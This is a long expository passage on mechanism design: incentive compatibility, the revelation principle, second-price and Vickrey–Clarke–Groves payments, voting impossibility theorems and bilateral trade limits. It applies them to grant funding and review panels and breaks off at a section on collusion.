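# Mechanism design: reward systems that resist gaming, and their use in research funding, peer review and evaluation

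## What mechanism design is and how it reverses game theory

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people who have their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not. The rules might govern an auction, an election, a tax or the award of a research grant. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Game theorists usually take the rules as fixed and predict how people will behave, such as how bidders will bid in an auction. A mechanism designer starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. For this reason, Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the field the "engineering" side of economic theory.

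Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who founded the field, described the reversal as a change in what is treated as unknown. Economists had traditionally taken the economic system as given. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, chose the word "design" to stress that the system is now the unknown. *Designing Economic Mechanisms* (2006) puts this more algebraically, treating a mechanism as one value of a variable that ranges over all possible mechanisms. The ordinary problem is to work out what will happen given certain people and rules, while Hurwicz's inverse problem is to find which rules, if any, will achieve a given goal with those people. For some goals no such rules exist, and proving this is also part of the subject.

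A designer who knows the goal may still lack the information needed to reach it. Maskin points out that an auctioneer who knew which bidder valued a painting most could simply give it to that bidder. But auctioneers don't know this, and the bidders, who know how much they value the painting, have reasons to hide or misstate it. So the rules have to get bidders to reveal that information during the auction.

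### The parts of a mechanism

Suppose a funder has three applicants and enough money for one grant. Each applicant knows their own project's merit, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the funder does not. The funder wants to support the best project, so it asks each applicant to state their project's merit, believes the answers, and gives the grant to whoever reports the highest number, drawing lots if there is a tie.

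The applicants here are the participants and the funder is the designer. A participant's *type* is whatever they privately know that matters to the outcome, such as the merit of the project or the value of the painting in the auction. A *message* is anything the rules allow a participant to send or do, such as stating a number, bidding, voting or submitting a forty-page proposal. The *outcome rule* determines what follows from each combination of messages. Here, the rule is "the highest number wins". The messages and the outcome rule together make up the *mechanism*. Economists call the designer's goal a *social choice function*, which lists the outcomes the designer would want for every possible combination of types. The funder's goal is to support the project with the highest true merit, but the outcome rule uses only stated merit.

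Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, also distinguishes a mechanism from a game. The outcome of a mechanism is a fact, such as who got the grant. A game also includes payoffs, which measure how much each participant likes that outcome. A funder can change its rules, but it must take applicants' preferences as given.

Theorists predict what people will do under a set of rules by looking for an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. A *dominant strategy* is a participant's best choice whatever the others do, and when everyone has one, the result is a dominant-strategy equilibrium. This is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium and gives a safer prediction, because nobody has to guess what the others will do. When participants do not know one another's types, as in the grant example, theorists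 use the Bayesian version of Nash equilibrium, in which each person does as well as possible on average, given their beliefs about the others' types.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice when the others also report truthfully. It is *strategyproof* if truthful reporting is best whatever the others do. Most mechanisms must also satisfy a *participation constraint*, which requires that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. *Gaming* means acting to raise one's reward under the rules without serving the purpose the rules were written for.

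Designers have to deal with *hidden information* and *hidden action*. Hidden information is what one party knows and another cannot see, such as how good a proposal is. Hidden action is behaviour that one party cannot observe or control, such as how hard a grant winner works once funded or how carefully a referee reads. Economists took their names for the resulting problems from insurance. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) uses "adverse selection" for the difficulty of getting people to share information honestly and "moral hazard" for the difficulty of getting them to act as planned when nobody is watching.

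### Why all three applicants exaggerate

Suppose the three projects have true merits of 80, 60 and 40. If everyone were honest, the project with 80 would win, but either of the other two applicants could beat it by writing 81. Writing 100 never lowers an applicant's chance of winning, whatever the other two write, and sometimes raises it, so it is a dominant strategy for all three. The funder receives three forms that say 100, learns nothing about which project is best, and draws lots. The best project therefore wins one time in three.

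This happens even when applicants are as honest as most people. The applicant with the strongest project exaggerates to avoid falling behind others who do. An appeal to honesty would, if anything, make things worse, because the applicants who followed it would lose to those who did not.

The funder can charge the winner. Suppose winning is worth 10 to an applicant with a strong project, which will lead to papers and promotion, and only 4 to an applicant with a weak one. If the winner must pay 6, only the strong applicants will want to win. Auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid are a refined version of this idea. Few funders want to sell grants, but the weeks that applicants spend on a proposal work like a payment. The funder can also investigate some claims and penalise the false ones, though investigations cost money.

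If a funder allows only one submission each, a researcher with five ideas has every reason to submit the best one, and the funder benefits from that private judgement without asking for it. However, the limit does not help the funder compare one researcher's best idea with another's. Awarding part of the money by lottery reduces what applicants can gain by exaggerating, which matters if exaggerating takes effort or carries risk. If it takes no effort and carries no risk, people will exaggerate for even a small gain.

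The remaining lever is to compare what different people report about the same thing, and this can be surprisingly powerful. Maskin illustrates it with an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 of the world both care mainly about the present, and in state 2 mainly about the future. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, and the authority does not. Alice wants convenience and Bob wants safety, so they rank the fuels as follows, best first:

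| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants both Alice and Bob to get a first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks each of them to name the state, picks the matching fuel if they agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore always tosses the coin and picks the right fuel half the time.

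Maskin's solution gives Alice and Bob two unlabelled moves each, which can be read as reports of the state. If both say 1, the authority still picks oil, and if both say 2, it still picks gas. Only the outcomes when they disagree change. The authority now picks coal if Alice says 1 and Bob says 2, and nuclear power if Alice says 2 and Bob says 1. Suppose the true state is 1. Bob does better by saying 1 whatever Alice says, since he gets oil instead of coal or nuclear power instead of gas. Alice then tells the truth too, because this gets her oil, while lying would get her nuclear power, her last choice. In state 2, Alice does better by telling the truth whatever Bob says, and Bob then does better by telling the truth as well. The authority therefore gets the right fuel in both states, even though neither Alice nor Bob cares about its goal.

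### Incentive and participation constraints in numbers

The conditions that a mechanism must satisfy are usually inequalities, and a trading example from Myerson illustrates them. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to them and either $100 or $20 to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are "keen", and the $80 seller and the $20 buyer are "reluctant". Both sides can gain from trade unless both are reluctant.

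A mediator proposes to ask both sides for their values and set the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a keen seller earns more on average by lying. If the seller admits to $0, the price will be $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. If the seller claims $80, the reluctant buyer won't buy, but the keen buyer will pay $90, for an average profit of $45. The keen buyer has the same reason to lie, so the plan fails even though it looks fair.

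Myerson then looks for a plan that survives. Let two keen traders always trade at $50. When one trader is keen and the other reluctant, let them trade with probability *q*, at a price that leaves the keen one a profit of *y*. A reluctant buyer would pay *y* for something worth $20 to them, so the participation constraint is *y* ≤ 20. A keen trader must do at least as well by honesty as by posing as reluctant:

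0.5*qy* + 0.5(50) ≥ 0.5*q*(100 − *y*)

This simplifies to *q* ≤ 25/(50 − *y*). Trade is most frequent when *y* = 20 and *q* = 5/6. At those values a keen trader expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, and so gains nothing by lying.

To keep traders honest when one is keen and the other reluctant, the mediator must call off one sale in six at random, though both sides could have gained from it. Such pairs make up half of all meetings, so the plan loses a worthwhile sale in one meeting out of twelve. Each cancellation is wasteful after the fact, but if the mediator let the sale go through, traders would again have a reason to lie. The random cancellations discourage lying because a trader who poses as reluctant risks losing a profitable sale, whereas an applicant who exaggerates in the grant example risks nothing.

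### The revelation principle

So far the designer has been trying out rules one at a time. This can't work as a general method because there are endless possible rules, including interviews, several rounds of bidding, points and vetoes. The revelation principle narrows the search to *direct mechanisms*, in which each participant only reports their own type. If a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, a direct mechanism can produce the same outcome in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully.

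The proof is short. This is roughly the version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007):

1. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. In that equilibrium a participant of type *t* sends a certain message; call it *m*(*t*).
2. Build a new mechanism in which participants only report their types. When someone reports *t*, the designer enters *m*(*t*) into the old mechanism on their behalf and carries out whatever result the old outcome rule gives.
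3. Suppose a participant of type *t* could gain by reporting some other type *t*′. Then that participant could have gained in the old mechanism as well, by sending *m*(*t*′) in place of *m*(*t*).
4. But *m*(*t*) was already their best message there, or the starting point would not have been an equilibrium. So the lie gains nothing, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the one the old mechanism produced.

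In other words, the designer makes the participants' exaggerations on their behalf. If all applicants to a fund overstate their merit by twenty points in equilibrium, the designer can ask for the truth, add the twenty points, and proceed as before. Myerson observes that anyone who wanted to deceive such a designer would have wanted to deceive themselves under the old rules. His version also covers actions the designer cannot observe. A trusted mediator collects confidential reports and recommends an action to each person, and everyone finds it best to obey.

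The construction does not improve outcomes, but it simplifies the search for the best attainable one. A theorist can look only at direct mechanisms that satisfy the incentive constraints, because if none of them can produce an outcome, no other mechanism can.

The grant example shows why this is useful. Suppose that the three applicants want the grant equally badly whatever their merit, that they know nothing about one another's projects, that their merits are independent draws from the same pool, and that they can make any claim equally easily, without checks, payments or penalties. Then no questionnaire, interview or scoring scheme based on their claims, including any not yet invented, can select a winner of higher expected merit than drawing lots would. To prove this, we need to consider only direct mechanisms with honest reporting. Let *P*(*r*) be an applicant's chance of winning after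 reporting merit *r*, when the others are honest. If *P*(90) were higher than *P*(40), an applicant with a merit of 40 would report 90, so *P* must be the same for every report. An applicant is then no more likely to win with a strong project than with a weak one, and the expected merit of the winner is the average merit of the pool, which drawing lots already achieves. Payments, checks and comparisons can help because each removes one of the assumptions.

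### What the principle leaves open

The principle does not guarantee that people will be honest, because honesty is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism and there may be others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at a price between the two if the buyer's is higher. This auction has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from some that are as good as is possible under any mechanism to some with no gains from trade.

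Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, shows the problem with a two-person game. Each player has a type, 0 or 1, and reports 0 or 1. Both get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and both get −1 if only one lies. Each therefore wants to do what the other does, so there is one equilibrium in which both tell the truth and another in which both lie. Whitmeyer, who calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism", proves that a designer can rely on it in every environment only by assuming that participants will play the designer's favourite equilibrium.

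A richer mechanism can sometimes do what no direct one can. Whitmeyer adds a third message to the game and sets the payoffs so that sending it is always better than lying. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth is better than sending the third message, so honesty is the only equilibrium and nobody uses the added message. A designer who can move money freely can also eliminate dishonest equilibria, at least when types are independent, each person's payoff depends only on their own type and the outcome, and money simply adds to that payoff. Whitmeyer shows how to do this at almost no cost to the designer by adjusting the payments while keeping their average the same for anyone facing honest opponents. Funders and journals can seldom move money freely, so they still face the problem of bad equilibria.

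The direct version may be impossible to run in practice. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the revelation principle does not guarantee a truthful mechanism that is simple, fast or even computable. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows that the principle can also fail when thinking and communicating take effort, because people will not report their whole type if doing so is too much work. A researcher's type may include everything they know about a project, which would not fit on an application form.

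Some mechanisms outside the direct class are just as impractical. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, discuss mechanisms in which each participant must describe everyone's preferences, so the messages grow with the size of the group. The slightest mistake by one person can lead to a very bad outcome for everyone. They add that people might reasonably object to revealing so much about themselves even if the outcome were perfect. The Academy says direct mechanisms are "not intended as descriptions of real-world institutions". Theorists use them to find out what is possible, then look for a workable procedure that achieves it.

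The proof also relies on assumptions that do not always hold in research funding. Wu (2020), in *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action*, lists three that earlier economists had identified. The designer must be able to commit to the rules, but a funder that learns an applicant's true minimum budget may be tempted to offer exactly that. There must be only one designer, whereas researchers can take a proposal to another funder. Lying must also take no more effort than telling the truth, but a convincing exaggeration can take a month to write.

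A further assumption is that the designer knows how likely each type is. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews what happens when the designer does not know these odds and one mechanism has to serve in many environments. The revelation principle then fails, and Hartline measures the loss by the "revelation gap", the share of the best attainable guarantee that a designer loses by using only direct, truthful mechanisms. With a single buyer and seller, the loss is total. Tossing a coin to decide which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer secures at least half of what a designer who knew the odds could achieve, but no direct, truthful mechanism guarantees any fixed fraction of it. The coin toss does better because the person making the offer can use what they know about the other side, which a report of their own value leaves out.

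In practice, designers often cannot even specify the game. Postlewaite and Schmeidler give the example of the delegates who drafted the United States constitution, who debated which outcomes a given set of rules would produce more than which outcomes were preferable. Committees that write funding rules face a similar problem and have less time to discuss it.

### How the field began

Maskin traces mechanism design back to nineteenth-century utopian socialists such as Robert Owen and Charles Fourier, who wanted to replace capitalism with something more humane. Its direct stimulus was the socialist calculation debate, an argument among economists that peaked in the 1930s. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that central planners could replicate the results of a free market and even correct its failures. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek disagreed. Myerson explains that the debate was not resolved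 because economists had no theory that covered both systems. They could show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions, but this did not prove that a planned economy could not do equally well. In 1945 Hayek proposed a basis for such a theory, arguing that the job of any economic system is to communicate knowledge scattered among many people.

According to Maskin, Hurwicz found the debate fascinating but was frustrated that neither side defined terms such as "decentralisation". In a 1960 paper he defined a mechanism as a system of communication in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. This definition let economists describe markets and planning boards in the same framework, which they at first used mostly to compare how much information different systems need. Hurwicz added incentives in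 a 1972 paper, which introduced incentive compatibility (in the strong form that this report calls strategyproofness) and the field's first impossibility theorem.

The main tools followed within a few years. Allan Gibbard published the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and by the end of the decade several economists, including Roger Myerson, had independently extended it to participants who are uncertain about one another's types. Myerson then generalised it to hidden action and to procedures with several stages. In 1977 Eric Maskin asked when a designer can make *every* equilibrium a good one. Part of the answer is a condition now called monotonicity. If an outcome is the right one in some situation, and circumstances change without lowering it against any alternative in anyone's ranking, it must still be the right one. Otherwise, no mechanism can reliably deliver the goal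 in Nash equilibrium.

*Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2015) reports that the new theory supports Hayek on two points in the old debate, under certain conditions. If one person's consumption does not affect others, the market needs less information than any other mechanism that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off. If there are also so many traders that none has market power, any efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism must produce the same trades as the market. Neither result covers public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. Published research is largely a public good, which is one reason funders and journals have to use rules to decide much of what a market would decide by price.

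Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Maskin and Myerson, gave his Nobel lecture on a weakness in the theory. Economists sometimes call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing because nobody gains by departing from it. Hurwicz replied that this compares only the moves the rules allow. The "true game" also includes illegal moves, and an applicant who would gain nothing by rewording a proposal might gain a good deal by inventing the preliminary data. Somebody therefore has to enforce the rules, and the enforcers have interests too. Hurwicz thought this problem was real but not fatal, partly because some judges and officials care about the rules they apply.

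## Payments that make honesty the best choice, and what no rule can achieve

A funder can discourage people from exaggerating how much they want a prize by charging the winners. If the charge is too low, people still exaggerate, and if it rises with the value they state, they understate it. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a charge that avoids both problems, and other economists later extended it to almost any group decision in which money can change hands. Theorists have also proved that some reasonable goals cannot be met when no money can change hands or when the payments must add up to zero.

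### The second-price auction

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to one bidder, 7 to another and 4 to a third. The seller doesn't know these values and wants the painting to go to the person who values it most. If the seller gives it away to whoever names the highest value, all three will name enormous numbers. If the winner pays their own bid, all three will bid less than the painting is worth to them, because they would gain nothing by winning at full value.

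How far bidders go below their true value depends on what they expect from their rivals. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey worked this out for *N* bidders who all believe that values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Each should bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, which is two thirds with three bidders. The bids are then about 6.7, 4.7 and 2.7, and the person who values the painting most wins. But if bidders have different expectations or miscalculate, the painting can go to someone who values it less.

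Vickrey's alternative is to collect sealed bids, give the painting to the highest bidder and charge that person the second-highest bid. If everyone is honest, the bidder who values the painting at 10 wins, pays 7 and gains 3. To see why nobody can do better than an honest bid, suppose a bidder values the painting at *w* and the highest other bid is *p*.

- If *w* is above *p*, an honest bid wins and gains *w* − *p*. Any other bid above *p* wins at the same price, and a bid below *p* loses the painting and the gain.
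- If *w* is below *p*, an honest bid loses and costs nothing. The bidder could win only by bidding *p* or more, and would then pay more than the painting is worth to them.
- If *w* equals *p*, the bidder gains nothing whether they win or lose.

Since *p* can be any number, the argument holds whatever the others bid, and the auction is strategyproof. In the example, the bidder with a value of 7 could win by bidding 11, but would pay 10 and lose 3. The bidder with a value of 10 could bid 8 and would still win and pay 7, but with a bid of 6 would lose the auction and miss a gain of 3.

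The rule works because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Charging the third-highest bid would also make the price independent of the winner's bid, but Vickrey showed that it encourages people to bid too much. With the same three bidders, the one with a value of 7 could bid 11, win, and pay only 4.

Vickrey also saw that bidders save effort, because they only need to work out what the item is worth to them, without studying the competition. The seller earns the same amount on average from both kinds of auction when bidders are alike and values are spread evenly. All of this assumes that bidders do not collude.

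### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The winner's payment in a second-price auction equals the loss the winner causes the other bidders. If the bidder who values the painting at 10 had not taken part, the bidder who values it at 7 would have won it, so the others are worse off by 7. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea to group decisions in the early 1970s.

Each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to them. The designer chooses the outcome *a* with the highest total reported value. Participant *i* then pays

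*p*ᵢ = max over *b* of Σ *v*ⱼ(*b*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*a*)

where *v*ⱼ(*b*) is the value that participant *j* reports for outcome *b*, and both sums run over everyone except *i*. The first term is the most that the others could have had if *i* did not count. The second is what they get now. The difference is the loss that *i*'s presence causes them.

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives a short proof that honesty is always best. After paying, participant *i* ends up with their own value for the chosen outcome, plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus the first term of the formula. *i* cannot influence that term because it depends only on other people's reports. So *i* wants the designer to choose the outcome with the highest total of *i*'s true value and the others' reported values. The designer chooses that outcome if *i* tells the truth.

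Suppose three research groups share a building and must decide whether to turn a seminar room into a microscope room. After paying its share of the cost, the imaging group would gain 20 (in thousands of dollars) and the chemistry group would gain 5. The theory group, which uses the seminar room, would lose 15. If the groups simply added up their reports, each would exaggerate without limit. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the total is 20 + 5 − 15 = 10, so the conversion goes ahead with these payments:

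| Group | Value | Total for the other two | Would the other two convert the room? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | +20 | −10 | No | 10 |
| Chemistry | +5 | +5 | Yes | 0 |
| Theory | −15 | +25 | Yes | 0 |

Only the imaging group changes the decision, so only it pays. It still gains 10 overall, and it can't do better by reporting less. If it reported 12, it would still pay 10, and if it reported 8, the conversion wouldn't happen. The theory group could block the conversion by claiming a loss of 30, but it would then pay 25 to avoid a loss of 15.

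The theory group ends up 15 worse off and gets no compensation. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives other reasons why people might object to the rule. Someone may have to pay even though the project doesn't go ahead. If one person would lose 5 from a project and four others would gain 1 each, the project is rejected and the person who stopped it pays 4. The rule also counts willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. Suppose two rich people would each pay 100 for a project that seriously harms 99 poor people, who can each pay only 1 to stop it. The project goes ahead, and the rich pay nothing because either one's support would have been enough.

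### Why the groups cannot have the money back

Splitting the imaging group's payment of 10 equally among the three groups, about 3.3 each, would give the chemistry group a reason to lie. If it reports −4 instead of +5, the total is 1 and the conversion still goes ahead, but the total without the imaging group falls to −19. The imaging group then pays 19, and each group's share rises to about 6.3. The chemistry group gains 3 by pretending to dislike a project it wants.

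The theory group can use the same trick by claiming a loss of 24. If both groups do this, the reported total falls to −8, and they block a conversion worth 10 to the three groups together.

A refund doesn't weaken a group's incentive to report honestly if it depends only on what the other groups report. But such refunds can't always return exactly the money collected. Osborne and Rubinstein state the general result that no strategyproof rule can both carry out a project exactly when its total value is positive and have payments that always add up to zero. The groups therefore have to give the money to somebody else, such as the university. If they expect the university to spend it on them, they again have a reason to misreport.

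Nisan shows that if the participants have not already divided a project's cost among themselves, the payments collected under the rule generally do not cover it.

### Voting without payments

Money lets people show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. In most votes, people can only rank the outcomes, which makes it much harder to ensure that they vote honestly.

Suppose a panel of five must fund one of three proposals, A, B or C. Each member votes for one proposal, and a tie goes to the proposal that arrived first, with A ahead of B and B ahead of C. Their true rankings are:

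| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 and 4 | B | A | C |
| 5 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, A and B get two votes each and A wins the tie. This is the worst result for member 5, who can vote for B instead and make it win three to two.

The panel might switch to a points system, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Honest rankings then give B seven points, A six and C two, so member 5 gets B without lying. But member 1 now has a reason to lie. Moving B from second place to last takes a point away from B, which leaves A and B tied at six points, and A wins the tie.

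The panel could go on changing the rules, but it would not find a good one that removes the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved what is now the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any voting rule that meets these conditions:

- The rule always picks one winner and makes no use of chance.
- At least three candidates can win, given the right votes.
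- Voters may rank the candidates in any order.

Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins. With only two candidates, an ordinary majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie.

Nisan derives the theorem from an earlier one by Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' rankings into a single collective ranking. Arrow required that if all voters submit the same ranking, it becomes the collective ranking, and that the collective order of any two candidates depends only on how voters order those two. With three or more candidates, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. Nisan uses a strategyproof voting rule to build a collective ranking. A ranks above B if A wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each voter's order between them unchanged. Nisan shows that if the voting rule were not a dictatorship, this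 way of ranking candidates would satisfy Arrow's conditions without being a dictatorship, which is impossible.

A more complicated procedure, such as several rounds of voting, doesn't help. By the revelation principle, if every member had a dominant strategy in such a procedure, the panel could turn it into a strategyproof ballot, and the theorem would apply to that ballot.

The theorem guarantees that under every rule of this kind except a dictatorship, some voter would gain by lying in some situation, but it doesn't establish how often people will lie. To see that lying would help, member 5 has to know that A and B are tied. Voters in a national election rarely have such precise information, but panel members who have just spent a day discussing the proposals may well have it.

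### Trades that no mechanism can save

Designers who use payments may need them to sum to zero, so that no outside money is required. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that a mechanism can do this and still choose efficiently if it need only be incentive compatible, not strategyproof. However, some people who know their own type would expect to do better by staying out, so the mechanism works only if taking part is compulsory.

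Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked what happens when people are free to refuse. They considered one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows only their own value for the object. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no mechanism can do all of the following:

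- make honest reporting an equilibrium
- leave neither trader expecting to lose by taking part
- run without an outside subsidy
- produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does

By the revelation principle, this rules out every form of bargaining between the two.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule requires an outside subsidy. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. The buyer pays the seller's value, 0.4, and the seller receives the buyer's value, 0.6, so neither can improve their price by lying. But each trader gains 0.2, while the sale creates only 0.2 in total, so someone else must supply the other 0.2. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average subsidy is 1/6 per meeting. This equals the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient, voluntary mechanism can work with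 a smaller average subsidy.

They also find the best mechanism for this case that needs no subsidy, which produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A double auction that sets the price at the midpoint of the two offers achieves this in one equilibrium, where a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12, at least whenever a sale is possible. When the values are 0.2 and 0.8, the seller asks for about 0.38, the buyer offers about 0.62, and they trade at 0.50. When the values are 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have helped both.

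The buyer values the item more than the seller does in half of all meetings, but only 9/32 of all meetings end in a sale. The traders miss 44% of the worthwhile sales. The missed sales are those with the least to gain, so they account for only about 16% of the total possible gains.

The result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. If the two trade at a fixed price of 2 whenever both agree, every worthwhile sale takes place. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, challenge the assumption about how people value money. They show that efficient trade is possible if the traders dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects what they will pay strongly enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

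According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, these problems tend to fade for private goods as more buyers and sellers join a market, but often get worse for public goods as the group grows. If taking part is voluntary and everyone has to agree, the chance of funding a public project can fall towards zero in large groups, even when all members know they could gain from it together. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French villages, which required unanimous consent.

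### Ruling out bad equilibria

People may end up in a bad equilibrium when a good one exists, even in a second-price auction. Suppose the three bidders know one another's values. The person who values the painting at 4 bids 20, and the other two bid 0. Neither of them wants to outbid 20, and the winner pays nothing, so nobody gains by changing their bid. The painting goes to the person who values it least. This outcome isn't very likely, since honest bidding is safer for everyone, but most mechanisms have no such safe choice.

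When the participants know one another's preferences but the designer does not, a mechanism can rule out bad Nash equilibria only if the designer's goal satisfies Maskin's monotonicity condition. Under this condition, an outcome that meets the goal must still meet it after preferences change, unless someone has come to like it less relative to some alternative.

Maskin shows why with a variation on the energy example. Alice and Bob now have these rankings, best first:

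| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | gas, oil, nuclear, coal |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |

The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. The states differ only in that Alice swaps her two least favourite fuels. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium that leads to oil in state 1. In state 2, Bob's preferences are the same, so he still has no reason to change what he does. Alice would change only if she could get gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil. But she also preferred gas in state 1, and would have changed then if that could have got it for her. The same behaviour is therefore still an equilibrium in state 2, and the authority gets oil when it wants nuclear power.

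The funding panel's one-vote rule fails the same test. A wins when all five members vote honestly. If member 5 then decides that B is better than C, honest voting elects B instead, even though A has not fallen in anyone's ranking. So no mechanism can guarantee the honest result of this vote in every Nash equilibrium. With at least three possible winners and no limits on how people may rank them, every rule that always names a single winner fails the test unless it is a dictatorship. Rules that accept several outcomes as equally good can pass, but then the designer must accept any of them.

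Monotonicity is enough on its own in most cases with three or more people. Maskin's only other condition is that one person cannot veto an outcome that everyone else puts first. This holds automatically when at least three people are dividing up money or goods, because each wants the largest share, so no two agree on the best outcome. A third person helps the designer work out whom to penalise. If Alice and Bob contradict each other, either could be lying, but when two people agree and a third does not, the odd one out is easier to identify.

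### Ways around the impossibility results

Each of these theorems rests on conditions, and designers make progress by giving one of them up.

Honesty can be the best choice when people's preferences follow a known pattern. Suppose five committee members must decide what share of a budget to reserve for young researchers. They want 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and each likes a result less the further it is from their own figure. If the committee takes the average, which is 25%, the member who wants 60% can raise it to 33% by asking for 100%. If the committee takes the middle figure, 20%, asking for 100% changes nothing. That member could move the result only by asking for less than 20%, which would lower it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because it covers only cases where voters might rank the options in any order.

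Payments can also make honesty the best choice, but they leave a surplus or a deficit. A designer can instead require less than strategyproofness. The survey *Implementation Theory* describes the results for dominant strategies as mainly negative and those for Nash equilibrium as more positive. But Nash equilibrium requires people to predict one another's behaviour correctly.

The panel can also remove any reason to lie by drawing one member at random and funding that member's favourite, because each member's vote then either decides the outcome or has no effect. But an eccentric choice can win, and the panel makes no use of what the other members know. More refined lotteries are not very different, because every strategyproof voting rule that uses chance is a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either only one person's vote matters or only two outcomes are possible.

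Finally, a designer can settle for a good enough result. In the trading example with values between 0 and 1, a mediator could fix the price at 0.5 and ask both sides whether they accept. Neither side can gain by lying, nobody trades at a loss, and no subsidy is needed. A sale happens in a quarter of meetings, but these sales capture 75% of the possible gain, compared with about 84% for the best mechanism. The mediator also doesn't need to calculate anything or trust the traders to find the right equilibrium.

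### What research institutions lose by not charging

Funders, journals and hiring committees rarely charge people according to the harm their success does to others. Without such payments, they cannot use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the most general way of making honesty a dominant strategy. When a panel votes on three or more proposals, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

Funders have good reasons not to charge for grants. Researchers' ability to pay depends on their wealth or their employer's. Even if they were all equally rich, an auction would give the grant to the person who wants it most, while a funder wants to support the project that will do the most for everyone else. Suppose a researcher whose job depends on a grant values it at 8 and a colleague values it at 5, but the first researcher's project has a merit of 40 and the colleague's has a merit of 80. In a second-price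 auction, both would bid honestly and the weaker project would get the grant.

The effort of writing a proposal is a poor replacement for money. Whoever receives a payment can use it, but nobody gets back the weeks spent on a failed application. The effort also doesn't vary with the harm to others. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment rises with the value of what the winner displaces and is zero if the winner displaces nothing, whereas an application takes the same number of weeks either way.

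An institution can create its own currency, such as a limited number of submissions or points for bidding on review slots. People will spend it carefully only if they have something else worth spending it on. Researchers who submit one paper a decade have little reason to save their points.

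## Collusion, false identities and rules that people misunderstand

The proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction assumes that each bidder is one person, acting alone, who understands the rules, trusts the seller to follow them, and cares only about the painting and its price. If the bidder who values the painting at 7 accepts a small bribe to stay away, the bidder who values it at 10 pays 4 instead of 7. The proof is still correct, because it only covers what one bidder can do while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. Other proofs of strategyproofness rest on much the same assumptions.

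### Acting together, or under several names

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule is especially easy for partners to exploit. In the microscope-room example, the imaging group paid 10 because its report changed the decision. Suppose the chemists report 20 instead of 5 to help the imaging group. The conversion would now go ahead even without the imaging group's report, so the imaging group pays nothing. The chemists also pay nothing, because the imaging group's 20 outweighs the theorists' 15 without them.

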